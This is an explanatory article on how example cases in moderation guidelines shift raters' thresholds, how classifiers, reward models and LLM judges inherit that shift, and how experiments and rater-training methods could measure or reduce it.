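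OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled items can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI also uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal policy-reading model should examine. The policy-reading model never sees content that those classifiers miss, so better examples in its prompt cannot help catch it.

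## How trained classifiers inherit a shifted line

If guideline examples shifted the threshold of the raters who labelled a classifier's training data, the classifier learns the shifted threshold and applies it until somebody retrains it. A developer can end the effect of examples in a judge's prompt by removing them, but a trained classifier has no prompt to edit.

A reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training, can also inherit a shifted threshold. If raters labelled each response as acceptable or violating, the reward model learns their threshold. If they only chose the better of two responses, they applied no threshold for it to inherit, but the worked examples could still affect their choices by changing which features they look at.

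### Why voting does not remove the shift

Combining the labels of several raters reduces only some kinds of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a label into three parts. One comes from the item, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everybody, another from the rater's lasting habits, and the third from passing circumstances such as tiredness. Averaging over many raters shrinks the last two because they differ between raters, but the error from the item remains because all raters share it.

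A shift caused by common examples also stays. Suppose the examples make every rater judge severity *b* points too leniently, and each rater's impression has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error of an average over *n* raters is then

*b*² + σ² / *n*.

With *b* = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the two terms are equal for four raters. With more raters, the shift is the larger term, and adding raters who read the same guideline does not reduce it.

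Platforms usually take a majority vote instead of an average, and a vote can make the effect of a shift larger. On the scale from the earlier three-group comparison, acceptable posts centre on 0 and violating posts on 2. Suppose a comment has a severity of 1.1 and the raters' noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If new guideline examples raise the threshold from 1.0 to 1.25, one rater's chance of flagging the comment falls from Φ(0.2), about 58%, to Φ(−0.3), about 38%. When each rater independently flags it with probability *p*, a majority of three does so with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which falls from about 62% to 33%.

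| Number of raters | Chance of a flag, threshold 1.0 | Chance of a flag, threshold 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 32.6% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 17.3% |

The gap grows from 20 points with one rater to 29 with three and 56 with fifteen, because voting strengthens whichever answer is more common. The comment lies between the two thresholds, so most raters flag it under the old examples and most accept it under the new ones.

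Voting narrows the gap for comments further from the line. For a comment at 0.5, the gap between the two thresholds is 9 points with one rater and 5 with three. Whichever examples the raters have read, a thank-you at 0 almost always stays up and a vicious comment at 2.5 almost always comes down, so most of the damage is to comments near the line.

A classifier works like a very large vote. It learns from many similar comments what share of raters would flag a comment like the one it is judging, and it normally flags the comment if that share is above half. The share passes one half exactly at the raters' threshold, so the classifier can be more consistent than any of the raters and still reproduce the full shift in their threshold.

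Random mistakes by raters don't move the line in this way, but mistakes in one direction do. Let *q* be the probability that a comment with certain features violates the rule. If raters mislabel a share ε of all comments at random, such a comment gets a "violating" label with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*. As long as ε is below one half, this is above one half exactly when *q* is, so a classifier that flags comments more likely than not to be labeled "violating" keeps its line at *q* = 0.5. If raters instead overlook a fifth of violations but never flag an acceptable comment, the probability is 0.8*q*, and the classifier flags only comments with *q* above 0.625.

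Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and consistent mistakes in training labels. They trained a model with about 395 million parameters to sort short messages, for instance by support topic, then repeated the training with some labels deliberately made wrong. The 1,065 test messages kept their original labels, and the model got 86.9% of them right when trained on unaltered data.

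| Wrong labels in the training data | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 |
| 20%, always the same wrong option for each right one | −7.4 |

When mistakes were equally frequent, consistent ones hurt performance more than twice as much as random ones. However, each result comes from a single training run. The consistent mistakes also used the option that earlier models had most often confused with the right one, so similarity between the options may explain part of the difference. A shifted threshold differs from both kinds of mistake because its errors lie close to the line.

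### Why the usual checks miss it

Agreement between raters is the most common check on label quality, but shared examples can raise agreement whichever way they move the line, as with the moderators whose thresholds started at 5.5 and 6.5. *JABER* (2026), a quality control method for labels from people and language models, addresses this by treating both a correct label and a shared bias as possible explanations for agreement. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) raises a similar problem with studies in which raters confirm or correct a suggested label. Some of these studies found that the suggestions did no harm, but they measured quality by agreement, and raters who saw the same suggestions might agree for that reason alone.

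A second round of labelling has the same weakness if it repeats the conditions of the first. In Khan and Misri's experiment, a language model wrote each training message to fit an intended label. A second pass then labelled the message without seeing that label, and the researchers dropped every message whose two labels differed. They point out that this can't remove an error that both passes make.

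Test sets usually come from the same labelling project as the training data. Suppose half of all posts are violating, and severity within each half has a standard deviation of 0.87, which together with the raters' noise gives the standard deviation of 1 used earlier. A large group of raters with a threshold of 1.25 labels both sets, and the classifier learns their line exactly. It scores 100% on the test, while a classifier with the original line at 1.0 scores 94%, because it flags the posts between 1.0 and 1.25 that the raters did not. As Beck notes, performance measures can't detect an error that occurs in both training and test data. Beck also passes on advice to have different people label the two sets, but this won't help if both groups read the same examples.

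Checks that use no test labels can fail too. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proposes choosing between models by how much their predictions vary when trained on different samples of the data. This worked well on 15 datasets with noisy labels, but Nikolaou lists asymmetric label noise, in which some labels are more likely to be wrong than others, among the cases where it fails. If every sample contains mistakes in the same direction, all the models learn much the same shifted line, and their predictions hardly vary.

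An independently labelled test set could reveal the shift if its raters know the rule but have seen different examples or none. If their threshold is 1.0, the shifted classifier's score drops from 100% to 94%. It misses 12% of the comments that these raters flag, all of them between 1.0 and 1.25, and raises no false alarms. An inaccurate classifier without a shift would make both kinds of error.

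The independent raters may also have a shifted line. A difference between the two test sets shows that the lines differ, but only items the rule settles can show which one is wrong. The test set also needs enough comments near the line. On a platform where most comments are harmless, a random sample might contain very few, so the classifier would score well on both sets even if its line had shifted.

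### Factual questions and rule violations

No published experiment appears to have trained classifiers on two sets of labels produced under guidelines that differ only in their examples. But the labels a classifier receives carry no record of what influenced them, so experiments that changed labels in other ways are still informative.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four rules: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. The forum guidelines banned threats, obscene language and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion. One group of crowd workers saw the rule and judged whether each item broke it. Another group never saw the rule and answered only factual questions, such as whether a comment contained obscene language. If a worker answered yes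 to any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could harm somebody. In the threshold model, workers who judged violations had a higher threshold.

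Each rule had 2,000 items, with 20 labels per item from each group. The researchers called an item contentious if at least 20% of its factual labels disagreed with the rest. For meals, the two groups' labels differed significantly on 38% of all items and 63% of contentious ones, which is expected if the effect is largest near the line. Comments did not follow this pattern, as the labels differed significantly on only 3.5% of them and slightly more often on the clear cases (4.9%). With 20 labels per group, the test could detect only large differences and may have missed many smaller ones.

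The researchers then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50 for the images and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They tested every model on new items labelled by workers who had judged violations. Under every rule, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The average accuracy loss was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% random label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

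For comments, switching ALBERT from factual labels to violation labels raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Keeping the factual labels and replacing ALBERT with BERT, a larger model, raised it by only 2.1 points. These results are less certain than those for images, because the comment models varied a lot between runs and not every statistical test found a significant difference.

The experiment shows that a difference in how people label can carry over into a trained model. It doesn't show how large the effect of guideline examples would be, since the two groups answered different questions and only one knew the rule. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers released the tasks in consecutive batches instead of assigning workers at random. The difference did remain after they controlled for age and gender.

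Balagopalan and colleagues advise anyone who uses a model to judge violations to test it on labels from people who judged violations in the same setting. A test set with factual labels would probably have hidden the shift.

### Different screens, same examples

The changes in *Annotation Sensitivity* were closer in size to what a new set of examples might cause. The study randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five screen designs. They all read the same tutorial, which included definitions and examples, and then labelled tweets as offensive, hateful, both or neither. Each of 3,000 tweets received three labels per design.

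| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The researchers trained BERT models on the labels from each design, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results over ten runs. Balanced accuracy on the combined test labels from all designs ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech.

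The models' predictions differed too. For offensive language, the single-screen design had the lowest flag rate, and its labels agreed least with those from the other designs. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.65 between this design and the others, and 0.72 among the others. For the trained models' predictions, the averages were 0.71 and 0.88, so both rose but the gap between them widened. This fits the idea that training averages out the raters' noise and keeps the systematic difference, although the study compares the models' predictions only with each other and doesn't report how many tweets each model flagged.

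Models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from other designs, which seems to contradict the argument about test sets. The likely reason is noise, because the researchers tested on individual labels instead of majority votes. In the invented example, the classifier with the matching line has a 6-point advantage when a large group votes on each test label, but only about a 1-point advantage when the labels come from single raters, who often disagree about the comments between the two lines. An advantage that small is easy to miss with 750 tweets. A test set with noisy labels may therefore not give a shifted classifier a higher score, but it will also be poor at revealing the shift.

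In a follow-up study, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same tweets in 12 task designs. A model's labels agreed closely when it repeated the task in the same design (median κ of 0.91), but less closely between designs (median κ of 0.76). The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. A developer who only repeats one setup could therefore think the labels are far more stable than they are.

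Asking both questions together lowered the share of offensive labels by 6 points among people but raised it by almost 3 points among the language models. Testing guideline examples on human raters might therefore poorly predict how those examples affect a language model that labels training data. Reiter and colleagues held the examples constant and trained no classifiers on the labels, so their study doesn't show how examples affect trained classifiers either.

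### Would a large pretrained model resist the shift?

BERT and ALBERT are tiny by current standards. A large language model is pretrained on so much text about abuse that it has some concept of harm before anyone trains it on labels, so it might correct the raters' shift instead of copying it. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels, gives this idea some support, because the strong model often becomes more accurate than the weak one. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how this can happen in a simplified mathematical setting. The strong model learns the easy features of the task from the weak model and uses its own pretraining for features that the weak model can't capture.

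A student model can surpass its teacher overall and still copy some of its errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that, for linear models, the student's performance depends on which of the teacher's errors are passed on to it, so the teacher's accuracy alone predicts it poorly. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the student's advantage can disappear when some groups are rare in the data and a misleading feature correlates with the label. A shifted threshold is probably among the easiest errors to copy, because it affects labels in the same direction throughout the data and a model can reproduce it by changing a single cut-off.

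The most direct evidence is that Dong and colleagues' models adopted a shifted threshold when they were trained on answers from copies that already had it. Those models were deciding when to call an outside tool, however, and their thresholds for judging harm may be harder to shift. The ALBERT model in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment had already been trained on many comments labelled for toxicity, and training it on factual labels still made it flag too many comments.

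In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) first had nine language models detect toxic text with only the name of the task in the prompt. Adding definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of their errors, so the models often kept to their first judgment. The researchers also gave the models definitions from other datasets, which did shift their judgments. With narrow definitions, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts, and with the broadest ones 9 to 13 points too many, but their stated confidence hardly changed.

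In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) also found that models' labels depend on the definition they receive. Across six concepts and three models, switching to a competing definition always changed more labels, on average, than rewording the same one. A model's line can apparently shift even when many of its judgments stay the same. Training on thousands of labels would presumably shift the line further than a prompt does, but neither study tested this.

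To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign raters to guideline examples A or B, both correctly labelled under the same rule, and train copies of the same pretrained model on each group's labels. They would then estimate the thresholds of the raters and the classifiers on the same independently labelled items and calculate

inherited share = (classifier threshold B − classifier threshold A) / (rater threshold B − rater threshold A).

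A share of 1 would mean that the classifiers inherited the whole shift, and a share of 0 that they inherited none of it. If pretraining protects a model from the shift, the share should be lowest for large models trained on few labels and rise as the number of labels grows. The experiment would need enough raters to show a clear difference between the two groups, since otherwise the share would be too uncertain to interpret.

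Even a share of 0 would not mean that the classifier applies the platform's rule. A classifier that does not learn the raters' line must get one from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining. The video site allows harsh criticism of a performance, but a classifier that learned a general concept of harm in pretraining might remove "The worst singing I have ever heard, every single note" however the raters had labelled it.

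## Choosing examples and measuring their effect

The easiest time to prevent examples from shifting raters' safety judgments is when a guideline writer chooses them, before labeling begins. Research on safety labels offers little direct guidance on choosing examples, but schools, employers and survey researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades.

### Pairs that enclose the line

An author can narrow down where the line falls by using two similar cases, one barely acceptable and one barely violating. On the video site, these could be the harsh review at severity 5.5 and the joke about the singer's weight at 7. Raters who trust both labels must set their thresholds between 5.5 and 7, so they can differ by at most 1.5 points. With examples at 2 and 10, they could differ by up to 8.

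If the two cases form a contrast pair, raters also learn which feature decides the label. In the research on idealized training, people without a written rule learned poorly from boundary cases, so contrast pairs are better suited to guidelines that state a specific rule and that raters can reread.

Good pairs are hard to find because both cases must be close to the boundary, yet the rule must still clearly determine how to rate each one. An author can check this by showing the unlabeled pair to several people who have not seen the other examples. If they disagree about a case, the people responsible for the policy should deliberately decide how to rate it.

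### Reasons for the labels

Giving a reason with an example draws raters' attention to the feature that decides its label. A rater who knows only that the joke about the singer's weight should be removed might think the topic is the problem, and also remove a compliment about the singer's weight loss. Adding the reason "it ridicules the singer's body" makes this mistake less likely. Mittal and colleagues' judge was slightly better at distinguishing toxic comments from non-toxic ones when its examples included explanations.

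Organizations that score school tests routinely explain their examples. According to the Alaska Department of Education's *Handscoring Requirements Process*, scorers typically receive several examples of each possible score, with notes on why each response earned it. In Washington State, teachers meet to review and approve such notes, along with the scoring rules and sample answers. The state's education office (OSPI) describes these meetings in *WCAS Field Test Rangefinding Work Group* (2023) and allows a full day for three or four sets of answers.

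The notes need this much care because a badly worded reason can change the rule. For example, "Remove, because it mentions the singer's weight" would also ban sympathetic comments about it. Reasons also take time to read and take up space in a judge's prompt.

### The range of cases

Test scorers call the search for examples range finding because it involves finding responses that represent the full range of scores, as the patent *Methods for range finding of open-ended assessments* explains. For each question in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school testing programme, staff choose examples from 200 sample answers, according to NCES, the federal agency for education statistics. A committee of teachers and subject experts reviews the selection.

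ETS, a US testing organization, recommends examples that cover different styles and approaches at every score, as well as unusual answers that are hard to score. Several experts should agree on each example's score, because an example without a clear score can mislead scorers. A good set of examples for the humiliation rule would include ridicule of people's bodies, intelligence and misfortunes, in both blunt and sarcastic wording.

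Shared examples can make raters more consistent with one another. *Goldilocks* (2021) added them to scales for rating how toxic a comment was, how filling a pictured meal would be, and how old a person in a photograph was. Consistency improved in the tasks where people had little shared understanding of the scale.

Examples that cover the full range are less useful for a yes-or-no label than for a scale. A scale with six scores has five thresholds, so scorers need examples of very good and very bad essays. A removal rule has only one threshold, and raters learn almost nothing about where it lies from the call to spread a clip of the singer crying. Such an extreme example may also raise the threshold through contrast, as one apparently did in Mittal and colleagues' experiment. A guideline author could therefore vary the kinds of violation freely, include few extreme ones and add a mild violation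 of the same kind beside each. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes a similar practice, in which the papers used to test new scorers sometimes include both a high "2" and a low "2".

The closest thing to a direct test of example choice comes from essay scoring. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), raters scored a set of writing samples under one rubric but with different anchor papers, which are sample essays that illustrate each score. The anchor papers came from either one school grade or three. The scores and rankings differed between the two conditions. The study presumes that the anchor papers, rather than a stricter group of raters, caused the differences. But anchor papers from other grades may have changed the standard itself rather than biased the scores, because "well developed" can mean one thing for a ten-year-old's essay and another for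 a thirteen-year-old's.

A shift in the overall level of scores is easier to miss than a change in ranking, because correlations between raters don't reveal it. Linn, Kiplinger and colleagues (1992), in *Cross-state comparability of judgments of student writing*, had readers from different US states score the same papers. The scores generally correlated well between states, but their level sometimes differed greatly even when the readers ranked the papers almost identically. These readers apparently judged quality alike but set different thresholds.

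### Practice with feedback

Employers often supplement written examples with frame-of-reference training. A trainer explains each dimension of performance and describes what employees do at different levels of it. Participants then rate a recorded performance, compare their ratings with those of experts and hear the reasons for any difference. *Rater training revisited*, a meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), found that this training improves rating accuracy. It included more than four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor.

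Rater training doesn't help in every study. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive training or not before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. With so few surgeons, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

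School tests combine examples with practice in much the same way. According to NCES's *Training Packets*, scorers read the scoring guide, then the anchor papers, and then practise on other papers. They must pass a test on 10 to 12 papers before they score longer answers. After a lunch break or another long pause, they may all score the same 10 to 20 papers again to keep their standards from drifting, according to NCES's *Calibration*. ETS also recommends including answers whose scores are already known in the ordinary work, so that supervisors notice errors quickly.

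A moderation team with enough time and enough comments with trustworthy labels could copy all of this. But raters trained this way also learn any shift in the experts' threshold, so some test labels should come from people who learned the rule from other examples.

### Common cases as a yardstick

Survey researchers have everyone rate the same cases, then use those ratings to correct people's other answers. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also asked the same question about five fictional people. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

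These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone rates the same fictional people, differences in their ratings show how differently they use the scale. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. After King and colleagues corrected for differences in how respondents used the scale, the order of the two countries reversed.

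The correction places people's ratings of themselves relative to their ratings of the vignettes. In a simplified version with two vignettes,

corrected rating = (own rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette).

A platform could correct severity scores the same way, using the harsh review and the weight joke as common cases. The scores below are invented.

| | Harsh review | Weight joke | New comment | Corrected score |
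|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Moderator 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

If the site removes everything with a score of 6 or more, only Moderator 2's score leads to removal. But Moderator 2 considers the new comment no worse than the harsh review, which is allowed to stay, while Moderator 1 places it halfway between the harsh review and the weight joke.

The method can also work with labels. Researchers place vignettes between adjacent answers, so *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four vignettes for a five-point scale. With only two labels, the shared cases should lie close to the boundary between them. A moderator's labels on a few dozen such comments give an estimate of that moderator's threshold.

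The correction assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the common cases as for everything else, and that everyone perceives the common cases alike, apart from random error. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions in eight countries in Africa and Asia. Neither held between countries, though the second held within some of them. Guideline examples that change which features raters notice would also violate the second assumption. The correction makes raters comparable but doesn't show where the line belongs. To place the line, someone has to know the correct labels of the common cases.

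King and colleagues recommended that people rate themselves before they read the vignettes. Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, reversed the order in randomized experiments and found that reading the vignettes first led people to define the scale in a shared way. They argue that this influence is "not a bias to avoid" because it better conveys what the question means. That is reasonable when the question is vague and the vignettes help to specify it, but it would not excuse examples that change a rater's label on a comment the rule already settles.

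Later studies make the benefit less certain. *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data* (Paccagnella and Guidolin, 2023) cites a small experiment with German students that did not confirm it. In the paper's own survey of Italian online banking customers, question order affected both how satisfied people felt and how they used the scale. The two effects went in opposite directions and could partly cancel out. Guideline examples might similarly change both how severe raters think content is and their threshold for flagging it, while the flag rate stays the same.

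Hopkins and King also tried merging the vignettes and the self-rating into one direct comparison, which made the answers inconsistent and less informative. A moderation team should therefore be wary of replacing the question "Does this comment violate the rule?" with "Is this comment worse than the example?"

### Recording the clause behind a label

Ruggeri and colleagues developed a method called guideline-centred annotation, in which annotators choose guideline clauses instead of labels. They tested it with four annotators, who classified 200 news sentences as subjective or objective using a guideline with 12 clauses. Two annotators chose clauses, and the other two chose labels directly.

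Choosing clauses took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for choosing labels. The two annotators who chose clauses disagreed on 115 sentences, but in 66 of these their clauses led to the same label. If they had recorded only labels, those 66 disagreements would have looked like agreement. The annotators who chose labels said they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the guideline mainly for difficult sentences.

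The same problem appeared in a classifier that Ruggeri and colleagues trained to match comments with clauses about sexism. It recognized about 790 sexist comments in a test set but matched 423 of them with the wrong clause, and those 423 would still count as successes in an ordinary accuracy score.

The clauses raters choose could also show whether they rely on examples. Two groups could get the same rule, with the weight joke included in only one group's guideline. If that group chooses "ridicules their body" more often, even for neutral remarks about appearance, the example has probably led them to read the clause more broadly. A rater who flags the compliment about the singer's divorce would have to choose "ridicules a misfortune", and a reviewer could see that the comment doesn't ridicule anything.

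The evidence would be indirect, because a rater might recognize an example and choose the clause printed beside it. A team could also ask raters which example most resembles the comment, but this would draw more attention to the examples. Existing guidelines would also need some rewriting, since the method hides the labels from raters. An example could show which clause applies but not whether the comment must be removed. Ruggeri and colleagues advise against asking for both a clause and a label, because raters might decide on the label first and then look for a clause to justify it.

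### An experiment with two sets of examples

To measure the effect directly, researchers could randomly assign raters to guidelines with the same rule but different examples. Random assignment is practical with professional scorers. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, assigned 66 of them to two kinds of training and had them all score the same 50 essays. An experiment on safety labels could have four steps:

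1. The researchers write example sets A and B, with the same number of examples, balance of labels, order and approximate length. For instance, the violating example could be the weight joke in A and the call to spread the clip in B. People who have seen neither set check that the rule settles every label.
2. They collect other comments, mostly near the line. One separate group rates the severity of these comments without examples, and another determines which of them the rule settles.
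3. They randomly assign raters to set A, set B or the rule alone. Everyone labels the same comments, each in a different random order.
4. They fit a flagging curve to each group's labels and compare the thresholds.

The flagging curve comes from the threshold model described at the beginning. It reaches 50% at the group's threshold and rises more gradually when judgments are noisier. Researchers should analyse settled and open comments separately, because a difference between groups A and B is a bias only on settled comments. Comparing each of these groups with the group without examples shows which set of examples moved the threshold.

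Comments far from the line are nearly useless for this purpose. For a comparison of two flag rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgments per group. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, with thresholds of 6 and 6.5 and noise of one point.

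| Severity of the comments | Flagged with set A | Flagged with set B | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31% | 16% | about 120 |
| 6.2 | 58% | 38% | about 100 |
| 7 | 84% | 69% | about 120 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.4% | about 2,500 |

The comments at 5.5 and 7 are almost as informative as the one at 6.2, and the rule determines how both should be rated. The researchers can therefore test for bias efficiently without relying on cases the rule leaves open.

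A smaller effect requires far more data. To detect a change from 50% to 55% flagged, which corresponds to a threshold shift of only 0.13 points here, each group needs about 1,560 independent judgments. Judgments by the same rater are not independent, because a strict rater tends to be strict about everything. If each rater judges *m* comments and any two labels by one rater have a correlation of ρ, the researchers must multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.05, this gives:

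| Comments per rater | Judgments per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 2,262 | 226 |
| 40 | 4,602 | 115 |
| 100 | 9,282 | 93 |

Each group needs at least 78 raters, however many comments each person labels. The researchers could reduce this number by having everyone label some comments before reading the examples, then subtracting each rater's initial threshold from their later one. But those first comments might also influence later judgments, as the opening reviews did in Toker and colleagues' study of calibration sets.

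Comparing one mild set of examples with one severe set can't show what severe examples do in general. The weight joke and the call to spread the clip differ in topic and wording as well as severity, and any of these differences might cause the shift. To isolate severity, the researchers would need several mild and several severe sets on varied topics.

### The same test on judges and classifiers

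The experiment is easier to run with a language model judge, because the same judge can label every comment once with each set, and its first label can't influence its second if the calls are separate. The researchers count the comments whose label changes. Suppose the judge flags 9% of comments only with set A and 4% only with set B, a difference of five percentage points. About 400 comments are enough to detect that difference with 80% power.

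Repeating the same call many times is a poor substitute for testing more comments, since it only measures the judge's response to one comment more precisely. The researchers should also shuffle the order of the examples and reword the prompt, so that they don't mistake the effect of order or wording for that of the examples themselves. If the judge's software reports the probability of each label, they can compare these probabilities to detect shifts too small to change a verdict.

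For classifiers, the researchers train one copy of the same model on group A's labels and another on group B's, then calculate the inherited share described earlier. Two classifiers can differ by chance, so the researchers should also split group A at random and train a copy on each half's labels. The gap between classifiers A and B is weak evidence that the examples had an effect unless it is clearly larger than the gap between these two copies.

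Researchers should use the same cut-off for all the classifiers, such as a probability of 0.5, because tuning each cut-off on independent labels would hide a pure threshold shift. After the experiment, the same tuning can correct such a shift without retraining, but it won't help a classifier that has learned to use the wrong features.

### When raters should see different examples

If every available set shifts the threshold a little, a platform can give different raters different correct sets so that the shifts partly cancel. Suppose that all sets share a shift of *b*, perhaps because their author prefers severe cases, and that each set adds its own random shift with a standard deviation of τ. If equal numbers of raters read each of *m* sets, the typical error in the group's average threshold is

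√(*b*² + τ² / *m*).

With *b* = 0.3 and τ = 0.4, the error is 0.50 points with one set, 0.36 with four and 0.32 with sixteen. Adding sets can't reduce it below 0.3, the shift they all share, although sets by different authors might have a smaller shared shift. Using more sets also means that the platform has to write and check more examples, and that its raters will disagree more often. Retrieving similar cases for each post, as some judges' systems do, also varies the examples, but everyone who judges a given post would still see the same ones.

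The shifts cancel only if several raters with different sets of examples label each comment, or if a classifier learns from all their labels together. When a single moderator decides, giving moderators different examples makes the outcome depend on who sees the comment and doesn't reduce the average error. In that case, one common set is better because the platform treats users alike and can measure the shared shift and correct it for everyone.

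Everyone should also read the same examples for cases the rule leaves open. The site may decide that "Whoever told you that you could sing owes you an apology" can stay, and an example is a good way to announce that decision. Because these cases have no correct label apart from the site's decision, averaging ratings made with different examples would not bring them closer to one, and varying the examples would only make the policy inconsistent. A guideline could therefore have a fixed set of examples to decide open cases and a rotating set to illustrate what the rule already settles.

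If examples make all reviewers more lenient in the same way, every reviewer may miss the same violation. This is especially dangerous when the violation could be very harmful, such as usable instructions for a weapon. Reviewers who have read different examples are less likely to all miss it, but this only helps if one reviewer's objection is enough to hold the item back, since a majority vote could still overrule the one person who noticed.
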